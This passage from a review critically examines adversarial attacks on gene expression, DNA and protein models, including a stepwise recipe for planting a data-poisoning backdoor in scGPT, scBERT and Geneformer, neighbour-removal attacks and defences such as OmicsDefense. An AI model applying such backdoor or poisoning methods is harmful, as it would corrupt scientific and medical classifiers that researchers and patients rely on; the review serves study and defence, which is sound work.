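| CD8 T cells, blood | 10 | 151 | 3 |
| Smooth muscle cells, lymph node | 17 | 2,121 | 43 |
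| Mesenchymal cells, kidney | 20 | 1,109 | 55 |
| Macrophages, liver | 28 | 1,806 | 65 |

Small changes to many genes or large changes to a few could therefore mislead the neural network. The large changes are unrealistic. With α = ε = 10, a value of 2 becomes 32 or −28, but on the usual logarithmic scale no gene's value can exceed about 9.2.

Fievet and colleagues conclude that the total change needed to mislead a classifier did not differ drastically, which is roughly right for the neural network alone but not between classifiers. For the neural network, counting only the ε part, the small steps add up to about 650 on average and the large ones to about 420. Misleading scAnnotatR took a total change of about 9, some 70 times less than misleading the neural network took for the same clusters with the same step size.

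A classifier that relies on few genes is easier to mislead by changing few genes, but those genes also define the cell type. Because CGD starts with the most distinctive genes, it may turn a profile into a reasonable example of the second type before the label changes. Fievet and colleagues acknowledge that less conspicuous genes would make better targets. The profiles that misled the neural network after 1,000 or more small changes are better candidates for true adversarial examples, although nobody has checked whether those cells would still be recognizable as their original type.

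### How far the trees can be trusted

Fievet and colleagues reported at a conference in July 2025 that all five classifiers failed when the changes were strong enough or of the right kind. The random forest was the most resistant in several tests. In one, its performance declined only slightly after the attack tested 4,000 genes with α = ε = 10, whereas testing 500 genes with α = ε = 1 had a large effect on scAnnotatR. Skovorodnikov and AlKhzaimi's tree models also resisted carefully chosen changes better than their deep models did.

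Trees seem to have an advantage against extreme values and changes to a single gene, but they are vulnerable to changes in many genes. In one cluster, 290 moderate changes were enough to change the forest's prediction, and random changes to hundreds of genes badly reduced the performance of both tree models in the FIMBA study. The attackers in both studies also had to guess where the trees' thresholds lie. An attacker with a copy of the forest could read every threshold and move each gene's value just past the nearest useful one. Neither study tested this, so the robust accuracy of tree models on gene expression data could be much lower than the results suggest.

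## Attacks on pretrained models of cells and DNA, 2022 to 2026

Many small changes in gene expression have no effect on some pretrained cell models, as with decision trees, because the models first convert expression values into tokens. These models learn from the profiles of millions of cells much as language models learn from text, for example by predicting hidden parts of a profile. Researchers then fine-tune them (train them further) for one task, such as identifying cell types.

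*CellxPert* (2026) compares the best-known pretrained cell models. scBERT, from 2022, covers about 16,000 genes per cell. scGPT was trained on about 33 million cells, and Geneformer on about 30 million, later extended to 95 million. All three are transformers, the type of network behind most language models.

### Ranks and bins

Geneformer uses only the order of the genes. It divides each gene's value by that gene's median nonzero value across the training cells, sorts the genes from the highest ratio to the lowest, and gives the network the sorted list of names. The list omits genes with no detected molecules. Dividing by the median prevents genes that are highly active in every cell from always taking the top places.

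scGPT uses each gene's name and a bin number. In each cell, it sorts the nonzero values into bins that hold roughly equal numbers of genes, and it keeps zero separate. With 50 bins and 1,000 active genes, each bin holds about 20 genes.

The table shows an invented cell with five genes and, for simplicity, only two bins for the nonzero values.

| Gene | Molecules | Typical value | Ratio | Place in Geneformer's list | scGPT bin |
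|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 13 | 4 | 3.25 | 1 | high |
| B | 5 | 2 | 2.5 | 2 | low |
| C | 40 | 20 | 2.0 | 3 | high |
| D | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 4 | low |
| E | 0 | 1 | 0 | none | zero |

If an attacker adds one molecule of gene B, its ratio rises to 3.0, which is still below A's. The order and the bins stay the same, so each network receives the same input as before and produces the same output.

Adding a second molecule to B raises its ratio to 3.5, and A and B swap places in Geneformer's list. scGPT's input stays the same because B has 7 molecules and A has 13. It changes only when B overtakes A at 14 molecules. B then moves to the high bin and A drops to the low one, although the attacker did not change A's count.

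Both models are most sensitive to changes that make a zero value positive. A single molecule of gene E adds E to Geneformer's list, ahead of D, and gives it a nonzero bin in scGPT. If the attacker may edit processed values, even a change from 0 to 0.001 makes E count as active. Suppose scGPT receives 3,000 genes, of which 1,000 are active, and the attacker raises every zero to 0.001. The 2,000 new values fill the lower two-thirds of the bins and push the 1,000 real ones into the top third. This drastic change to the tokens fits within an L∞ budget of 0.001, although a sequencing machine cannot count a thousandth of a molecule.

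The size of a numerical change is therefore a poor guide to its effect on these models, and the number of altered tokens is a better one. Converting expression values to tokens also masks the gradient, because a gene's rank or bin changes only in jumps, so an attacker would need BPDA or a gradient-free search. But an extremely high value only moves a gene to the top of the list or into the top bin, so the huge values that misled the neural network of Fievet and colleagues should do much less damage to these models.

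### Noise tests and a shortage of attacks

*Fundamental Limitations of Foundation Models in Single-Cell Transcriptomics* compared the two kinds of token using random noise. ("Foundation model" is another name for a large pretrained model.) In a data set of about 13,000 myeloid cells, a family of immune cells, adding noise to the expression values of 20% of the cells lowered accuracy by 11% for scGPT and SCMAMBA-2, which both use bins, and by 8% for Geneformer. The study suggests that binning loses information about how genes compare with one another. The results fit this explanation, but the gap is small and the models also differ in size and design. Across the study's two data sets, Seurat's statistical method, which isn't pretrained, was 9% more accurate than Geneformer without any noise.

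A pilot study, *(Be Cautious!) Bio-Foundation Models Are Not Yet Robust to Biologically Plausible Perturbations*, reports that laboratory errors, data preparation mistakes and ordinary processing choices all make pretrained biological models less reliable. These changes are realistic but, like random noise in images, are not chosen to mislead a particular model, so they may not reveal its worst failures.

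*RobustCell* (2026) is a framework for attacking and defending methods that analyse gene expression. It defines an attack as a perturbation of benign data that can significantly lower a method's performance. This definition is broader than that of an adversarial example, because it can include random noise and does not require the correct answer to stay the same.

Very few published studies have tried to mislead an already trained Geneformer or scGPT by deliberately editing a cell's expression profile. None of the five classifiers that Fievet and colleagues attacked was a pretrained cell model. Nobody yet knows how many genes an attacker would have to change to alter the output of one of these models.

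### Removing the neighbours

In *CohortHijack*, Vashagh and Vashagh (2026) found a way to change a cell's label without editing its profile. Many annotation tools first label each cell separately and then adjust the label to fit similar cells in the same data set. The attacker changes the label by removing some of those other cells.

In their main experiments, p is the list of probabilities that a classifier gives a cell's possible types, and h is the average of the same lists for its 25 nearest neighbours, with confident neighbours counting more. The final score of each type is proportional to

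αp + λh,

where α and λ set the weight of the cell and of its neighbours. Both were 1 in the main experiments. Suppose the classifier gives a cell a 45% probability of being a monocyte and 55% of being a dendritic cell, while its neighbours average 70% for monocyte. The combined figure for monocyte is 57.5%. If the attacker removes enough monocytes to lower the neighbours' average to 50%, the figure falls to 47.5% and the label changes.

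Vashagh and Vashagh chose 1,200 target cells that the tool had labelled correctly but with relatively low confidence. Half came from the standard set of blood cells, and half from Paul15, a set of developing blood cells. With a linear support vector machine on Paul15, removing a random 5% of the other cells changed 1.6% of the targets' labels. Removing the nearest cells changed 11.3%, and removing cells with the same label changed 17.4%. On the standard blood cells, the same three removals changed 0.4%, 4.7% and 5.7% of the labels.

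Removing the most useful cells found by a search changed the labels of 24.3% of the Paul15 targets. Successful attacks typically removed only 0.64% of the cells and changed fewer than 0.4% of the other labels. No labels changed when λ was zero, which confirms that the neighbours caused the changes.

This attack avoids the usual dispute about the true label because the target cell's profile does not change, so its correct type must stay the same. The success rates apply only to cells whose classification was uncertain and would be lower for randomly selected cells.

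Vashagh and Vashagh also tested CellTypist, a published tool with a pretrained classifier for immune cells. CellTypist groups similar cells and can give each group its most common label. The attack targeted 30 cells whose own label differed from their group's. Removing the 1% of other cells nearest the target changed the final label for 46.7% of targets, and removing a random 1% changed it for 26.7%. Much of the effect therefore came from unstable grouping rather than from the choice of which cells to remove. The targets were chosen because their two labels disagreed, regardless of whether the final label was correct, so some changes may have corrected a mistake.

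### Backdoors in cell models

Most security research on pretrained cell models concerns backdoors, which an attacker plants during training, rather than adversarial examples. Pretrained models are exposed to backdoors because users often download both the model and the fine-tuning data from strangers.

Feng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling potential threats*, planted a backdoor in scGPT while fine-tuning it to identify cells of the human pancreas. They

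1. chose a target label, the cells that make pancreatic polypeptide, a hormone;
2. selected cells of other types, equal in number to 5% of the training set, favouring those with the most varied gene expression;
3. set every expression value below 2 in these cells to zero and randomly altered the rest, keeping each cell's total constant;
4. gave these cells the target label and fine-tuned the model on the whole set.

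The missing low values are the trigger. The table shows how the models performed on unaltered cells before and after the attack, and how often the trigger produced the target label.

| Model | Clean accuracy, normal model (%) | Clean accuracy, backdoored model (%) | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| scGPT | 96.8 | 96.2 | 97.6 |
| scBERT | 96.6 | 96.8 | 100 |
| Geneformer | 86.2 | 85.7 | 100 |

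Geneformer needed a different trigger, designed for ranks, and the attack's success rate against it is an average over several target labels. On a further set of myeloid cells, where the models had to identify the cancer type, the attack succeeded 98.6% of the time against scGPT and 98.7% against scBERT. A user who checked only the accuracy on ordinary cells would not notice any of these attacks.

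Feng and colleagues consider the poisoned cells well hidden because they are scattered among normal cells on a UMAP plot. But counting each cell's values between zero and two might expose them, because it is unusual for a cell to have almost none. Raising the cut-off above two made the attack more successful, probably because the trigger became more distinctive, which should also make it easier to find.

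Their suggested defences include inspecting the data, retraining suspicious models on clean cells, and comparing a downloaded file's digital fingerprint with the one from its publisher. This comparison can show whether somebody replaced the file, but not whether the publisher's own copy was poisoned.

*OmicsDefense*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, looks for the poisoned samples using weighted divergence filtering. On pancreas and myeloid cells, it reduced attack success rates by an average of 98.7% across seven models, including Geneformer and scGPT, and preserved accuracy on clean cells. A relative reduction of that size would lower a success rate of 97.6% to about 1.3%. Like any defence, the filter needs testing against adaptive attacks. It also doesn't protect a cleanly trained model from adversarial examples, because that model's training data contains no poisoned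 samples to find.

### Text attacks on DNA

DNA is a sequence of four chemical letters, A, C, G and T, so the inputs to a pretrained DNA model are already discrete. Some models use short groups of letters as tokens. Attacks on text are therefore easy to reuse on DNA models.

Luo, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *GenoArmory*, fine-tuned five pretrained DNA models on 26 data sets and attacked them with four methods. Two of these, TextFooler and BERT-Attack, replace the most influential words. The others were PGD and FIMBA, the attack on gene expression classifiers. One kind of task was to recognise promoters, the stretches of DNA where a cell starts copying a gene into RNA. The sequences were 70 to 1,000 letters long. The table shows the average success rates, which here mean the relative fall in accuracy, so a fall from 90% to 9% is a success rate of 90%.

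| Attack | DNABERT-2 | NT | NT2 | GenomeOcean | HyenaDNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | 96.2 | 99.9 | 99.6 | 99.6 | 99.8 |
| TextFooler | 92.4 | 96.7 | 96.6 | 99.5 | 88.5 |
| PGD | 38.3 | 38.2 | 34.4 | 36.6 | 47.9 |
| FIMBA | 39.9 | 37.7 | 36.5 | 41.1 | 30.4 |

Luo and colleagues conclude that GenomeOcean, which can also generate DNA, is more vulnerable than models built for classification. The evidence is thin, because GenomeOcean is the only generative model in the comparison and the average success rates across the four attacks range only from 66.6% for HyenaDNA to 69.2% for GenomeOcean. They also suggest that NT2 resists attacks better than NT because it divides DNA into tokens of varying length, but NT2's published tokeniser uses groups of six letters, as NT's does.

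Adversarial training with TextFooler examples mostly helped against TextFooler. NT retained 3.3% of its original accuracy under TextFooler before this training and 42.9% after it, but under BERT-Attack the share rose only from 0.13% to 0.21%. Luo and colleagues then trained the models on GenoAdv, a collection of examples from several attacks, and report an improvement of 34.71% over training with TextFooler alone. However, the largest absolute gain was about 4.4 percentage points, and three of the fifteen results got worse.

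Storing each of the model's numbers in only eight bits had a larger effect in some cases. It cut TextFooler's success rate against DNABERT-2 from 92.4% to 19.9%, but BERT-Attack's rate against NT fell only from 99.9% to 99.4%. Luo and colleagues think the rounding makes the model less sensitive to small changes. The rounding may also hide the small score differences that TextFooler uses to choose its next edit, in which case a better search would restore much of its success rate.

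### Whether edited DNA keeps its function

Luo and colleagues' success rates near 100% measure lost accuracy, without testing whether the altered sequences still do the same job in a cell. The rates would be alarming if the sequences kept their function. But TextFooler replaces words with synonyms, and a group of DNA letters in a promoter has none. Luo and colleagues point out that changing one letter can have substantial biological consequences.

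They also found that the attacks often edit biologically important regions, which they take as a sign that the models have learned meaningful features. But this also weakens the case that the models are wrong. If an attack destroys the part of a promoter that makes it work, the sequence may no longer be a promoter, and the model would then be right to change its answer.

Genes that code for proteins allow a safer kind of edit. A cell reads them in groups of three letters, called codons, and several codons can stand for the same building block. GAA and GAG, for example, both stand for glutamic acid, so swapping them leaves the protein unchanged, although it can affect how much of the protein the cell makes. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness in Classification tasks* (2024) attacked DNA language models by replacing single letters, changing codons, and using back-translation, which in biology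 means working backwards from a protein to a DNA sequence that could encode it. All three attacks sharply reduced performance, and adversarial training improved both robustness and accuracy. When the correct label depends on the protein, a prediction that changes after a protein-preserving codon swap is good evidence of a real error. Promoters don't code for proteins, so the same swap in a promoter could change the correct label.

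Luo and colleagues credit a similar set of attacks to Daniel Mas Montserrat and Alexander Ioannidis, apparently by mistake. Their 2023 paper, *Adversarial attacks on genotype sequences*, instead concerned genotypes, which record the variant a person carries at each of many positions where human DNA differs. According to *SafeGenes*, Mas Montserrat and Ioannidis used white-box gradient attacks on neural networks that classify genomic data. Enough changes to a genotype file can make it a typical record of somebody else, even though the person it came from has not changed. If a model predicts ancestry, for instance, its new answer may be right for the altered file, a difficulty that also arises with cell profiles.

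*Enhancing Genomic Foundation Model Robustness through Iterative Black-Box Adversarial Training* (2025) attacked a promoter classifier built on DNABERT-2, with edits designed to be more plausible. It used a genetic algorithm constrained to preserve the sequence's balance of G and C letters, keep known short patterns intact, and favour the letter swaps most common in nature. Replacing two or three of 300 letters often changed the classifier's answer.

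These edits leave 99% of the sequence unchanged, so a changed prediction is more likely to be a real mistake by the model than it is when an attack replaces tokens wholesale. But there are about 120 million ways to replace exactly three letters in 300, and a search for the most influential ones may find changes that matter to the cell. The restrictions ensure that the altered sequence looks like ordinary DNA, though it may not work like the original. A laboratory could settle this by attaching each version to a gene and measuring how much RNA the gene produces.

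### Changes that match no sequence

*SafeGenes* attacked models of proteins, which are chains of 20 kinds of amino acid. The models belong to the ESM family and learn by predicting hidden amino acids. The task was to decide whether a variant that changes one amino acid causes an inherited heart disease or is harmless. For a protein sequence s, the model adds up the logarithms of the probabilities it assigns to the amino acids that are actually there, giving a total PLL(s). The score of a variant is

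λ = |PLL(normal protein) − PLL(variant)|,

and the probability that it causes disease is 2/(1 + e^−λ) − 1. If the model finds both versions equally likely, λ is 0 and so is the probability. A λ of 1.1 gives about 50%, and a λ of 3 gives about 91%.

The first attack applied FGSM with ε = 0.01 to the amino acid embeddings. For variants linked to heart muscle disease, AUROC fell from 0.80 to 0.62 in one analysis and from 0.78 to 0.73 in another. For variants linked to irregular heart rhythms, AUROC fell from 0.80 to 0.78. In both groups, the scores of harmful variants dropped more than those of harmless ones.

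The second attack placed ten artificial embeddings in front of every protein and adjusted them until harmless variants looked harmful. It lowered AUROC by up to 10 percentage points, with the largest drops in the smaller models. The paper is unclear about what the attacker could change. One passage says that the attack updated the entire model along with the added embeddings, another that it updated only the embeddings, and a third that it also trained the final classification layer. If the attack changed the model itself, those changes may account for part of the drop, and the result does not show that the original model was vulnerable.

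Neither attack produces a protein sequence. Each amino acid has one fixed embedding, and FGSM moves it to a nearby point that corresponds to no amino acid. The ten added embeddings need not correspond to amino acids either. Papernot and colleagues always ended with real words when they attacked film reviews, but *SafeGenes* does not replace the altered embeddings with real amino acids. Doing so would create a new problem, because the result would be a different variant, which may have a different effect on the heart. The experiments therefore measure how sensitive the models are to changes in their embeddings, and an attacker who could submit only protein sequences could not carry out either attack.

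## Whether gene expression models share the weakness found in images

Researchers have changed the answers of nearly every gene expression classifier they have attacked. This alone doesn't show that these classifiers have the weakness found in image networks, because any classifier changes its answer if its input changes enough. Four things made the failures on images surprising:

- the change was small compared with the ordinary differences between photographs;
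- the picture still showed the same object;
- random noise of the same size did almost no harm;
- the altered picture often fooled other networks too.

All four can be checked for gene expression. RNA measurements contain errors, so the first should also require a change to be small compared with those errors, as well as with the differences between cells.

### How far the attacks move a cell

In Sadria and colleagues' scaled data, an FGSM step with ε = 1.2 probably changes each of the 1,200 simulated genes by 1.2 standard deviations, which gives the whole step an L2 length of 1.2 × √1200, or about 42. On the same scale, a typical cell is √1200 ≈ 35 from the average cell, and two unrelated cells are √2400 ≈ 49 apart.

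The table makes the same calculation for CIFAR-10, whose 3,072 pixel values have a standard deviation of about 0.25.

| | CIFAR-10 images, ε = 8/255 | Simulated cells, ε = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Change per input value, in standard deviations | 0.13 | 1.2 |
| L2 length of the whole change | 1.7 | 42 |
| Typical distance between two unrelated inputs | 20 | 49 |
| Change as a share of that distance | 9% | 85% |

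Skovorodnikov and AlKhzaimi let FGSM change each gene's value by up to a quarter of that gene's range, about eight times the share of a pixel's range that 8/255 allows. The gap may be wider in standard deviations. A standard deviation is at most half the range, so this budget is at least half a standard deviation, four times the CIFAR-10 figure. If a few extreme samples stretch a gene's range to ten standard deviations, as can easily happen, the budget is 2.5 standard deviations, twenty times the CIFAR-10 figure.

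### Errors in the measurements

Nobody can sequence the same cell twice, because the first measurement destroys it. *BEARscc determines robustness of single-cell clusters using simulated technical replicates* describes a program that simulates repeated measurements instead. To check the program, the researchers diluted RNA from human brain tissue to the amount found in one cell and sequenced 48 such samples, which differed only because of measurement error.

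Most of the error comes from RNA molecules that the chemistry misses. One experiment in *Single-cell polyadenylation site mapping reveals 3′ isoform choice variability* captured an average of 4% of the RNA molecules. At that rate, a gene with 25 RNA molecules in the cell yields one counted molecule on average, and none 36% of the time. If the same cell were measured twice, only one of the two measurements would detect the gene as active 46% of the time. *Cell-JEPA* (2026) puts the rate of these missed detections, called dropouts, above 90% in single-cell data.

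Other studies measured the error in different ways:

- *Single-cell RNA-seq transcriptome analysis of linear and circular RNAs* compared repeated measurements of about as much RNA as one cell contains. Depending on the method, 74% to 82% of reasonably active genes agreed to within a factor of four.
- *Precision and Accuracy in Quantitative Measurement of Gene Expression* randomly divided cells of one type from one person into three groups and added up the counts in each. Across 14 brain data sets, the median gene's standard deviation between groups was 68% of its mean, compared with 11% to 39% for bulk sequencing.
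- *UMI-count modeling and differential expression analysis for single-cell RNA sequencing* compared two replicates for each of four laboratory protocols. Between 596 and 5,156 genes appeared to differ, but only seven did so under all four protocols.

An attack that looks large may therefore be no larger than the noise. If measurement error caused half of each gene's variance, two measurements of the same cell would be about 35 units apart on the scale that Sadria and colleagues used, compared with 42 units for their attack. But the errors in thousands of genes are unrelated, so they mostly cancel out in a classifier that adds up evidence from many genes, while the changes in an FGSM step all push the classifier's answer the same way.

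Batch effects are a closer comparison. A batch is a set of cells processed together, and small differences in handling shift all its cells in the same direction. In data from three people, *Batch effects and the effective design of single-cell gene expression studies* reports that the batch explains a median of 4% of the variance in a gene's expression, and the person explains 8%. If 4% held for all 1,200 genes, two batches would typically differ by √(2 × 0.04 × 1200), or about 10 units, which is about a quarter the length of the FGSM step.

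This difference between random and shared errors also matters for the attacks of Fievet and colleagues, who changed a whole group of cells at once. Their small-step attack made the neural network relabel 139 CD8 T cells by changing 151 genes. Counting only the fixed step of 0.5, this moves each cell a distance of 0.5 × √151 ≈ 6. That is small for one cell, since two measurements of the same cell that differed by one molecule in each of 1,000 genes could easily be 35 apart on the same logarithmic scale. But independent errors shrink to about 3 when averaged over 139 cells, while the attack's change stays at 6, about twice as large, because every cell receives it.

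### Limits that fit gene counts

An L∞ limit on scaled expression values allows changes that no sequencing machine could produce and forbids some that happen all the time. Suppose every cell has 5,000 counted molecules, and 1% of cells have one molecule from a particular gene while the rest have none. After the usual processing, one molecule gives a value of 1.10, and the gene's standard deviation is about 0.11. A limit of 1.2 standard deviations then allows a change of about 0.07 of a molecule. The smallest change that can occur is one whole molecule, and adding it moves the value by ten standard deviations.

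An attack also can't lower a count below zero. If 90% of a profile's entries are zero and an attack changes every gene, lowering a random half of them, about 45% of its changes are impossible. Adding molecules raises the cell's total, and the software divides every count by that total. Adding 100 molecules to a cell with 5,000 therefore lowers the normalised value of each unchanged gene by about 2%.

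An attack that respects these limits would edit the counts and let the software process them again. Let c be the list of counts, k the change, T the processing, f the classifier and N the cell's total count. The attacker would maximise the loss

L(f(T(c + k)), y),

subject to

- every kᵢ is a whole number;
- cᵢ + kᵢ ≥ 0 for every gene;
- ‖k‖₂ ≤ √(2N).

The last limit is the typical distance between two measurements of the same cell if each count varies by chance with a variance equal to its mean. For 5,000 molecules, this distance is 100. Adding one molecule to each of 1,000 genes moves the measurement by only 32, so a limit based on measurement noise still leaves the attacker a great deal of freedom. The 2013 attacks on PDF files followed similar rules, since they could only add whole keywords.

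Whole-number edits may also be the most effective. *Do single-cell foundation models need 512 dimensions for one number?* (2026) reports that most of what pretrained cell models gain on later tasks comes from whether a gene was detected at all. Changing a count from zero to one would therefore alter the information these models use most.

Genes also depend on one another, which the L0, L2 and L∞ norms do not take into account. Suppose two genes have unit variance and a correlation of 0.9. Raising both by 1 gives a change of the same size in all three norms as raising one and lowering the other by 1. The Mahalanobis distance, which does take correlation into account, is 1.03 for the first change and 4.47 for the second. The second change would make a cell look much less like a real one.

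Targonski and colleagues partly addressed this by drawing their artificial target profiles from a distribution with the covariance of the target tissue. However, their larger data set averages only 220 samples per tissue. A covariance matrix estimated from that many samples can describe variation in at most 219 independent directions, while the profiles contained up to 4,386 genes. The term also only rewards the generator for approaching such a profile and does not rule out implausible combinations of genes.

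### Random changes of the same size

If the argument from linearity holds for gene expression classifiers, they should, like image networks, be much more sensitive to chosen changes than to random ones. With 1,200 equally important genes, random changes would typically shift the score only about 3% as much as chosen changes of the same size. Another reason to expect little harm from random errors is that many genes carry the same information about a cell's identity, as Cell-JEPA suggests.

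The gene expression studies provide little direct evidence of this contrast. In their main text, Sadria and colleagues report no test with random noise of the same size. Skovorodnikov and AlKhzaimi replaced the values of randomly chosen genes with random ones, but did not match the size of these changes to that of their other attacks. For a gene at the bottom of its range, a random value is on average 1 unit away, twice the largest change FGSM could make.

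The single-gene attacks by Fievet and colleagues allow a comparison they did not make, between chosen genes and random ones. Of about 247,000 possible ways to switch a single gene on or off, only 185 misled scType, the classifier that uses lists of marker genes. A randomly chosen gene would therefore have worked less than 0.1% of the time, even though the search may have missed a few successes. When genes were given aberrant values instead, most changes misled the neural network, so an attacker hardly needed to choose the gene.

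Vashagh and Vashagh made the most careful comparison, between targeted removal of neighbouring cells and random removal of the same number. On the Paul15 blood cells, removing cells with the target's own label changed a logistic regression classifier's prediction for 15.0% of targets, compared with 1.4% for random removal. This contrast did not appear in a CellTypist test of 30 cells whose individual label agreed with that of their group. Removing the nearest 1% of the other cells changed one of the 30 labels, and random removal changed slightly more on average.

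Researchers have tested pretrained cell models with random errors but rarely with deliberately chosen ones. In *Fundamental Limitations of Foundation Models in Single-Cell Transcriptomics*, Gaussian noise in 20% of the cells lowered scGPT's accuracy by 11%. If this means percentage points and the whole drop came from the noisy cells, scGPT lost more than half of its correct answers on those cells. A model that ordinary noise disrupts this badly has a broader problem than image networks, which cope well with small random changes. But this comparison depends heavily on the size of the noise, and nobody has attacked these models with deliberately chosen changes of the same size.

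The type of random error also matters. *A vision foundation model for single-cell biology via spatial gene cartography* (2026) tested scGPT, scFoundation and Geneformer alongside scVision, a model that draws each cell as an image with a fixed place for every gene. When the researchers reduced all the counts, the models that rely on the order of the genes held up better, since the order barely changes. In scVision, lower counts dim the whole image, while missing genes leave holes in it but don't change its layout.

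Biological models are not necessarily more sensitive to chosen changes than to other changes. Duan and Zhang, in *Bio-Foundation Models Are Not Yet Robust*, report 2,128 experiments on models of proteins and electron microscope images, none of which involved gene expression. CryoDRGN, which reconstructs a molecule's shape from many such images, kept a resolution of 3.50 ångströms at every listed strength of PGD attack. Shifting the images worsened it to 64.66 ångströms at the highest strength. A stronger attack might have done more harm, but combining many images may also have averaged out the perturbations.

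### When the cell type itself changes

The most serious objection to these attacks is that some may turn the expression profile of one cell type into that of another, in which case a classifier that reports the new type is correct. This objection clearly applies to the attack by Targonski and colleagues, whose generator was meant to produce typical profiles of the target tissue.

It probably also applies to much of the work by Sadria and colleagues, whose simulated cells belonged to nine types. If the types were equally common and cell type explained half of each gene's variance, two types would typically differ by 1.06 standard deviations per gene. An attacker allowed to change every gene by 1.2 standard deviations could then move most genes from one type's average to the other's. The typical difference would exceed 1.2 only if cell type explained more than about 64% of the variance.

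Defenders of the attacks can reply that changing one gene doesn't turn a B cell into a blood vessel (endothelial) cell. This is convincing for *ICAM1*, the gene that made scType relabel B cells as endothelial cells, but less convincing for *PF4*, a genuine platelet marker, because switching it on gives a classifier a good reason to consider platelets.

The reply is weaker for many tiny changes. Thousands of weak differences can together provide strong evidence of a cell's type. In the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues, reversing the weak features made the wrong class more probable. Fievet and colleagues misled their neural network with small changes, more than 1,000 in some groups of cells, and these may have had the same effect. The small size of each change does not show which type the altered cells resemble more, but comparing them with independently sorted cells of both types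 would.

### Fooling a second classifier

None of the gene expression studies directly tested whether an adversarial example made for one classifier fools another. Fievet and colleagues attacked all five classifiers on the same cells with the same single-gene changes, so their results allow an estimate. Of the 185 changes that misled scType, at most two could also have misled CHETAH and at most six scAnnotatR, because the search found only that many successful changes for each. It found none for the random forest or the neural network.

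This result is very different from those for images, but comparing scType with a neural network is not a fair test of transferability. Image networks share weaknesses because they learn similar features from similar data. scType takes its marker genes from a database, so there is little reason to expect it to share weaknesses with a network that learned from the cells. The closest equivalent to the image tests would be to train two neural networks on cells from different donors and attack them with small changes to many genes. Researchers already have the models and data needed for this.

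The table sets the main attacks against the four criteria, with image networks for comparison.

| Attack | Small change | Same true label | Much worse than a random change of equal size | Fools other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image networks, small ε | yes | usually | yes | often |
| Targonski and colleagues, generator | no: up to a gene's whole range | doubtful | no test | no test |
| Sadria and colleagues, FGSM and PGD | no: 42 units for FGSM | doubtful | no test in the main text | no test in the main text |
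| Skovorodnikov and AlKhzaimi, FGSM and Auto-PGD | no: a quarter of the range | no check | no test at equal size | no test |
| Skovorodnikov and AlKhzaimi, copying a misclassified neighbour | no: hundreds of genes | likely, but no check | no test at equal size | no test |
| Fievet and colleagues, one gene on or off in scType | yes | very likely for *ICAM1* | yes | rarely, by indirect evidence |
| Fievet and colleagues, aberrant values in the neural network | no | the profile is impossible | no | rarely, by indirect evidence |
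| Fievet and colleagues, small changes to many genes | per cell, but not for the group | no check | no test | no test |
| Vashagh and Vashagh, removing other cells | the target's profile stays the same | yes | yes on Paul15, but not for stable cells in CellTypist | no test |

The *ICAM1* attack and the removal of neighbouring cells come closest to the failures seen in images, but they differ in kind because the first exploits a short list of markers and the second a step that corrects labels after classification. The neural networks, which most resemble image classifiers, have so far failed mainly under changes that were too large or whose effect on the true label nobody checked. They may well have the same weakness as image classifiers, since the argument from linearity applies to any model that adds up many inputs, but experiments have not yet established this.

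### Who could alter a profile

An attacker needs access to the sample, the file of measurements or the model's training data. Public data are the easiest to reach. Skovorodnikov and AlKhzaimi warn that anyone can download an open data set, alter it and upload it again. Dumitras and Pop, in *Toward a “Poisoner’s Handbook” for Biological Databases*, point out that nobody knows whether databases would detect deliberately altered DNA sequences.

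Accidental errors have already spread this way. Around 2012 or 2013, a large database listed the gut bacterium *Gemmiger formicilis* under the wrong group, and other databases copied the mistake. Scientists at meetings then commented on how common that group seemed to be in human stool. Dumitras and Pop say the error was corrected before it affected published results, but one website still had the old classification in April 2026. These examples concern reference data, so they show how someone might poison a model's training rather than mislead a finished model. The backdoors that Feng and colleagues planted in cell models also depend on access to training data.

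Researchers usually suggest fraud as the motive for attacks on medical models. The Berkman Klein Center (2019), several of whose researchers co-wrote the *Science* article on such attacks, acknowledged that adversarial examples had not yet had a significant impact outside the laboratory. Matthew Lungren, a radiology researcher at Stanford, was more sceptical. "There are a lot of easier ways to defraud the system, frankly," he said in Axios' *A blind spot for medical AI* (2019).

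His objection is even stronger for gene expression. A dishonest laboratory worker could swap two tubes, and someone with access to the files could replace a patient's profile with a real one from somebody else. Neither would need to know anything about the classifier, and the substituted profile would look natural because it would be real. A tiny perturbation helps an attacker only if somebody compares the altered profile with the original and overlooks small differences. A digital fingerprint of the file would reveal a change of any size. Vashagh and Vashagh used such a fingerprint to confirm that their target's profile had not changed, so their attack would pass a check of that profile alone, but a check of the complete data set would expose the missing cells.

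### Attacks as a measure of sensitivity to error

Even if there is no realistic attacker, the experiments might show how well classifiers handle mistakes. Fievet and colleagues regard this as a main purpose of adversarial attacks and designed several of their changes to imitate technical faults. Lungren also supports testing medical models more rigorously, despite his doubts about fraud.

However, an attack finds the worst case, which random error is very unlikely to produce. A classifier that fails under PGD may still correctly label almost every cell that a laboratory measures, while one that withstands a weak attack may fail when a laboratory changes its chemistry. Xian, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specification*, argue that tests should depend on the model's task. A test of a cell-type classifier would then include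 missed molecules, lower total counts and shifts between batches, each at the sizes that laboratories observe.

Removing cells from a data set can be either an attack or routine work. Analysts discard poor-quality cells and often keep only a sample of a large data set, and Vashagh and Vashagh note that either step may change the labels of the remaining cells. Analysts can measure this risk by repeating the annotation with different random samples.

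Batch effects need a different test because they are neither random nor designed to mislead a model. A laboratory could measure the average shift between two of its own batches, add increasing multiples of it to every cell, and record the multiple at which the labels begin to change. It would have to repeat this for each protocol, since the replicate comparison found only seven genes that appeared to shift under all four.
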